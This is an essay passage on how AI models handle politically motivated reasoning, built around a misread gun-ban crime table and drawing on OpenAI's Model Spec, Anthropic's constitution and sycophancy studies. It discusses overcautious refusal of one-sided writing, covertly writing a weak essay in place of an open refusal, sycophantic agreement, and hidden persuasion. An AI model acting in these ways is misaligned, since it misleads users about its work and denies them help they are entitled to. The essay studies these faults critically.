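Data alone can't settle whether to ban concealed handguns. If the reply makes that clear, the voter can accept the 75% and 84% figures and still oppose the ban, so they have less reason to resist the arithmetic.

The support for separating facts from values in an answer is indirect. The practice fits Kahan and colleagues' advice to separate facts from group loyalty, but none of the trials described so far tested whether it makes people read evidence more accurately.

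Factual questions can't always be separated from value questions. Whether a gun ban "works" depends on whether the measure is all crime, shootings or suicides, and choosing among these is partly a value judgment. A voter who loses the factual argument can also start opposing the ban on grounds of liberty. That may well be a rationalization, but at least it doesn't require misreading the data.

### State uncertainty, whichever side it hurts

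If the cities were a random sample, the 9-point difference between 75% and 84% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true difference could be very small. The earlier warning about causes also applies. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models.

An assistant that warns about causation only when a result displeases the user gives that user an excuse to dismiss it, even though the warning is correct. A developer can test for this by swapping the column headings in the data table and asking the same question again. The conclusion should reverse, but the warnings should stay the same.

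Too many warnings can obscure the comparison. An estimate with its uncertainty, such as "9 points, give or take 8", is shorter than a paragraph on the issue's complexity and harder to exaggerate into a claim that nobody knows anything.

### Ask the user a question

An assistant can ask users for their reasons, or what evidence would change their minds. The Socratic trials and Leung and Urminsky's exercise in imagining the opposite search, both described earlier, suggest this helps somewhat.

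An assistant could also ask the voter to work out the percentage of cities with a ban where crime rose, instead of giving the answer. This might teach people more than BallotBot did, but the voter would have to do the calculation, and voters who like the 223 figure have little reason to do it. For a table like this one, the assistant should probably give the percentages first and ask questions afterwards.

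Asking people what would change their minds probably works best before they see the evidence. The same was true of telling people they would have to justify their judgments in the studies Kunda reviewed. So if a voter asks an assistant to find studies on gun bans, it could first ask what result the voter would count as evidence against their view. People in a hurry will find this irritating, so the question should be easy to skip.

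### Give both sides' best case

According to Kunda, the best argument against a person's view removes an easy justification for holding it. The trials of disagreeing bots offer some support for this, but people may also distrust a reply that argues against them, as they did in the ChatGPT studies of selective exposure.

To give "the other side", an assistant has to know which side the user is on, and it may guess wrong. It can avoid guessing by giving users in both camps the best case for each side. A supporter of gun bans should recognise the case for the ban as one they would make themselves, and an opponent should recognise the case against it in the same way. This approach belongs in answers about whether to have the ban, but inventing a best case for the claim that 223 is the number to look at would be false balance again.

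### A better answer about the gun table

An assistant could do most of this in well under 200 words:

> No, this table points the other way. Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of the cities without one (107 of 128). The 223 looks large because the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban. The table doesn't prove that bans cut crime either, because the difference is 9 points, give or take about 8, and cities that pass bans may differ from other cities in ways that affect crime. Whether to support a ban also depends on how you weigh public safety against the freedom to carry a gun. If you're preparing a case against the ban, you can fairly argue that this table is weak evidence for it. I can write that case, and the best case for the ban too. If another study suggested to you that bans raise crime, I can compare the two.

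The main difference between the replies is that the poor one gave 223 and 107 without saying they were out of 298 and 128 cities. Its vague remark that some researchers disagree looked balanced but gave the voter nothing to check.

The better reply also contradicts the voter in its first word, which some people will dislike. It softens this by explaining why the 223 looks convincing, and it doesn't guess at the voter's motives or mention misinformation. OpenAI faults a model for dismissing a user's view politically "beyond factual disagreement", for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes. By that definition, a plain "no" to a false reading isn't lecturing.

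The reply also gives a voter who opposes the ban an honest way to use the table, which is to point out how little it proves.

### Requests for advocacy

A request for proof that a table shows something is a factual question, even if it is worded as an order. A speech against a handgun ban is advocacy, and the assistant can choose arguments for one side without misstating any fact. But users with different purposes may make the same request. "Give me the strongest argument against handgun bans" could come from a student assigned that side in a debate, a campaigner writing a leaflet, or someone who lost an argument and wants to feel right again.

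| What the assistant does | Debate student | Campaigner | Person defending a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Gets no help with the assignment | Uses another assistant | Keeps the belief, perhaps with a new grievance |
| Writes the case | Gets what they need | Gets a usable draft | Gets better arguments for the belief |
| Writes the case and notes what it leaves out | Learns what opponents will say | Can prepare a reply | Sees the main weakness |
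| Writes the case and offers the opposing one | Can practise both sides | Can ignore the offer | Can ignore the offer |

Refusing one-sided requests is hard to defend as useful. It avoids supplying rationalizations and propaganda, and an open refusal is honest. But it treats the student and the campaigner as suspects because of what someone else might do, and political argument is an ordinary part of democratic life. Refusals can also be uneven, as GPT-6 Luna's were in the email test described earlier. Deliberately writing a weak essay is worse than refusing openly, because it hides the refusal from the user.

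Simply writing the one-sided case is most useful to the student and the campaigner, and it respects their right to decide what to do with it. People don't expect a campaign speech to be neutral. This justification is weaker when the user is the reader, because they may treat the speech as a summary of the evidence. Rathje and colleagues' experiments suggest that one-sided facts harden opinions even when the assistant adds no flattery. Instructing the assistant to use only accurate claims helps, as it did in the conspiracy trials, but an assistant can still mislead with true statements.

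The assistant can address that remaining problem by adding a note on what the case leaves out. The note should name the omission in one or two sentences, outside the draft so that the user can delete it. For a speech against the ban, it might read: "This leaves out the studies that found less gun crime after bans. Your opponent will probably start there." That is useful to all three people, unlike a generic disclaimer such as "There are many views on this topic."

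Little evidence supports such notes. Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that a passing acknowledgement does very little, but they didn't test a specific and inconvenient one. The notes are a small inconvenience to the user unless the assistant attaches one to every joke and slogan. If it attaches them only to one party's requests, it introduces a slant.

An offer to write the opposing case adds only a line to the reply and leaves the decision with the user. It probably does little for the person who most needs to read that case, because someone who wants to feel right can ignore the offer. If the assistant writes the opposing case without asking, that person may read it, but a campaigner who wanted only one side gets a reply twice as long, half of which is useless to them.

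The assistant can't reliably tell these users apart, so its default should work tolerably well for all of them. Writing the case with a short, specific note does this. If the assistant guesses wrong, the student only has to delete two sentences, which is much less trouble than a refusal. The wording of a request can also show who will read the answer. A speech, leaflet or essay is for someone else. When a user writes "prove to me" or "show me that", the user is usually the reader, so the factual answer should come first. A student who has mentioned the debate doesn't need the note, although many would want it.

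### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI has allowed one-sided writing on request since at least 2023. Its guidelines from that year, quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt woke criticism culture war rules*, gave the example of a user who asks for an argument for burning more fossil fuels. The assistant was supposed to provide the argument "without qualifiers", which rules out the kind of note suggested above. It was not supposed to argue in its own voice for ideas that had led to massive loss of life, such as genocide or slavery, but it could describe the arguments that historical figures had made.

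The first Model Spec, published in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its defaults, which are behaviours the model should drop when the situation calls for it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, adds that ideally a user's request is enough to override a default. In early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions as long as the model promoted no agenda. The version from that time, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, called for fair representation of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources". The words "significant" and "reliable" offer some protection against false balance, though someone still has to judge which viewpoints qualify.

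Under another rule, the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI uses this rule as an example of wording that different models may interpret differently. It found the problem when it had a model rank replies according to the Spec, to compare those rankings with people's own preferences.

OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. As OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains, the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports what this means for contested questions:

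- The model approaches questions objectively by default.
- Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective.
- It should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

These rules settle many cases. A user who asks for a speech against the ban has explicitly asked for a perspective, while a user whose past conversations sound Republican has not. "Show me that bans raise crime" is more difficult, because it could be an explicit request for one side or a badly worded question. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach the model little about difficult cases.

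Assistants also need to apply the rules about memory carefully. A new part of the Spec covers how past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want, but the model must not use them to guess which political answer would please the user. CITP's audit, which began two days after the revision, suggests that ChatGPT was not yet following this rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

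Anthropic's main published guidance is the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would accept. This reticence applies only where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like it.

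The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so persuasive writing that a user has asked for, such as the debate student's speech, doesn't count as lying. The poor reply about the gun table isn't exempt, because it presents its answer to a factual question as true.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's document, which relies on rules of action, with Anthropic's, which relies on character and virtue. Both should lead to much the same reply in the gun example. An auditor can check a rule like "do not infer a perspective" more easily than a virtue, but virtues may work better for requests that nobody foresaw.

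### Persuasion that the user can't see

Even under a rule against changing people's minds, an assistant must correct false readings, and correcting a misreading of the gun table may well change the voter's mind. The voter needs to be able to see how. A voter can check a comparison of 75% with 84%, but people who used Walter's Ukraine bot couldn't inspect its arguments in the same way, because each side saw only the set meant for it.

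The same objection applies to an assistant that privately decides a user is rationalizing and steers them without telling them. According to a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that seeks immediate approval fails its users, but one that privately decides what a person "really" wants undermines their ability to choose. The model can raise facts and consequences the person may have overlooked, and the person decides what to make of them. Under this approach, an assistant can note what a speech leaves out but cannot secretly weaken the speech.

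OpenAI's rules also let developers ask for a particular perspective. A campaign could therefore build an assistant on an OpenAI model, and voters might think its answers are neutral. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study shifted toward a hidden slant, so a developer that sets a political perspective should disclose it to users at the start of the conversation.

### Users who would rather hear agreement

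In OpenAI's tests of its own models, the models rarely dismissed the user's view or refused without good reason. When bias appeared, the model usually presented opinions as its own, covered one side more than the other, or amplified the user's emotional language. Fear of lecturing is a common reason for making assistants agreeable, but at least for those models, echoing the user was a more common fault than dismissing the user's view.

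The commercial worry is that candid assistants lose customers. However, Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* cites a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished that AI did better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections.

People choose differently after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about personal matters with three unlabelled assistants: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed.

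If that figure carried over to politics, the partisan gap could widen. On the rough values in the previous section, the gap widens once more than 46% of users get answers that confirm their views. If 54.6% did and everyone else got unwelcome answers, the gap among users would widen by about 0.9 points. But personal advice differs from politics, and choosing among three free assistants in an experiment differs from leaving a product that one also uses for spreadsheets.

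The reasons people gave are more useful to a designer than the percentage. Those who chose the agreeing assistant more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate comparison, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. They rated the agreeing one higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but no better for information.

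Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given an assistant talked to it every other day. People with the agreeing assistant felt increasingly understood and found the conversations more helpful. Over the three weeks, they became no more certain of their views than people with the neutral assistant. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

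These results suggest that an assistant could offer much of what people like about agreement without agreeing. It can restate the voter's concern accurately, explain why the 223 looked persuasive and ask a follow-up question before or after it says that the table supports the opposite conclusion. Hruschka and Appel's listening bot did something similar, with some success. No one has yet tested whether people would go back to such an assistant week after week if a more flattering one were available.
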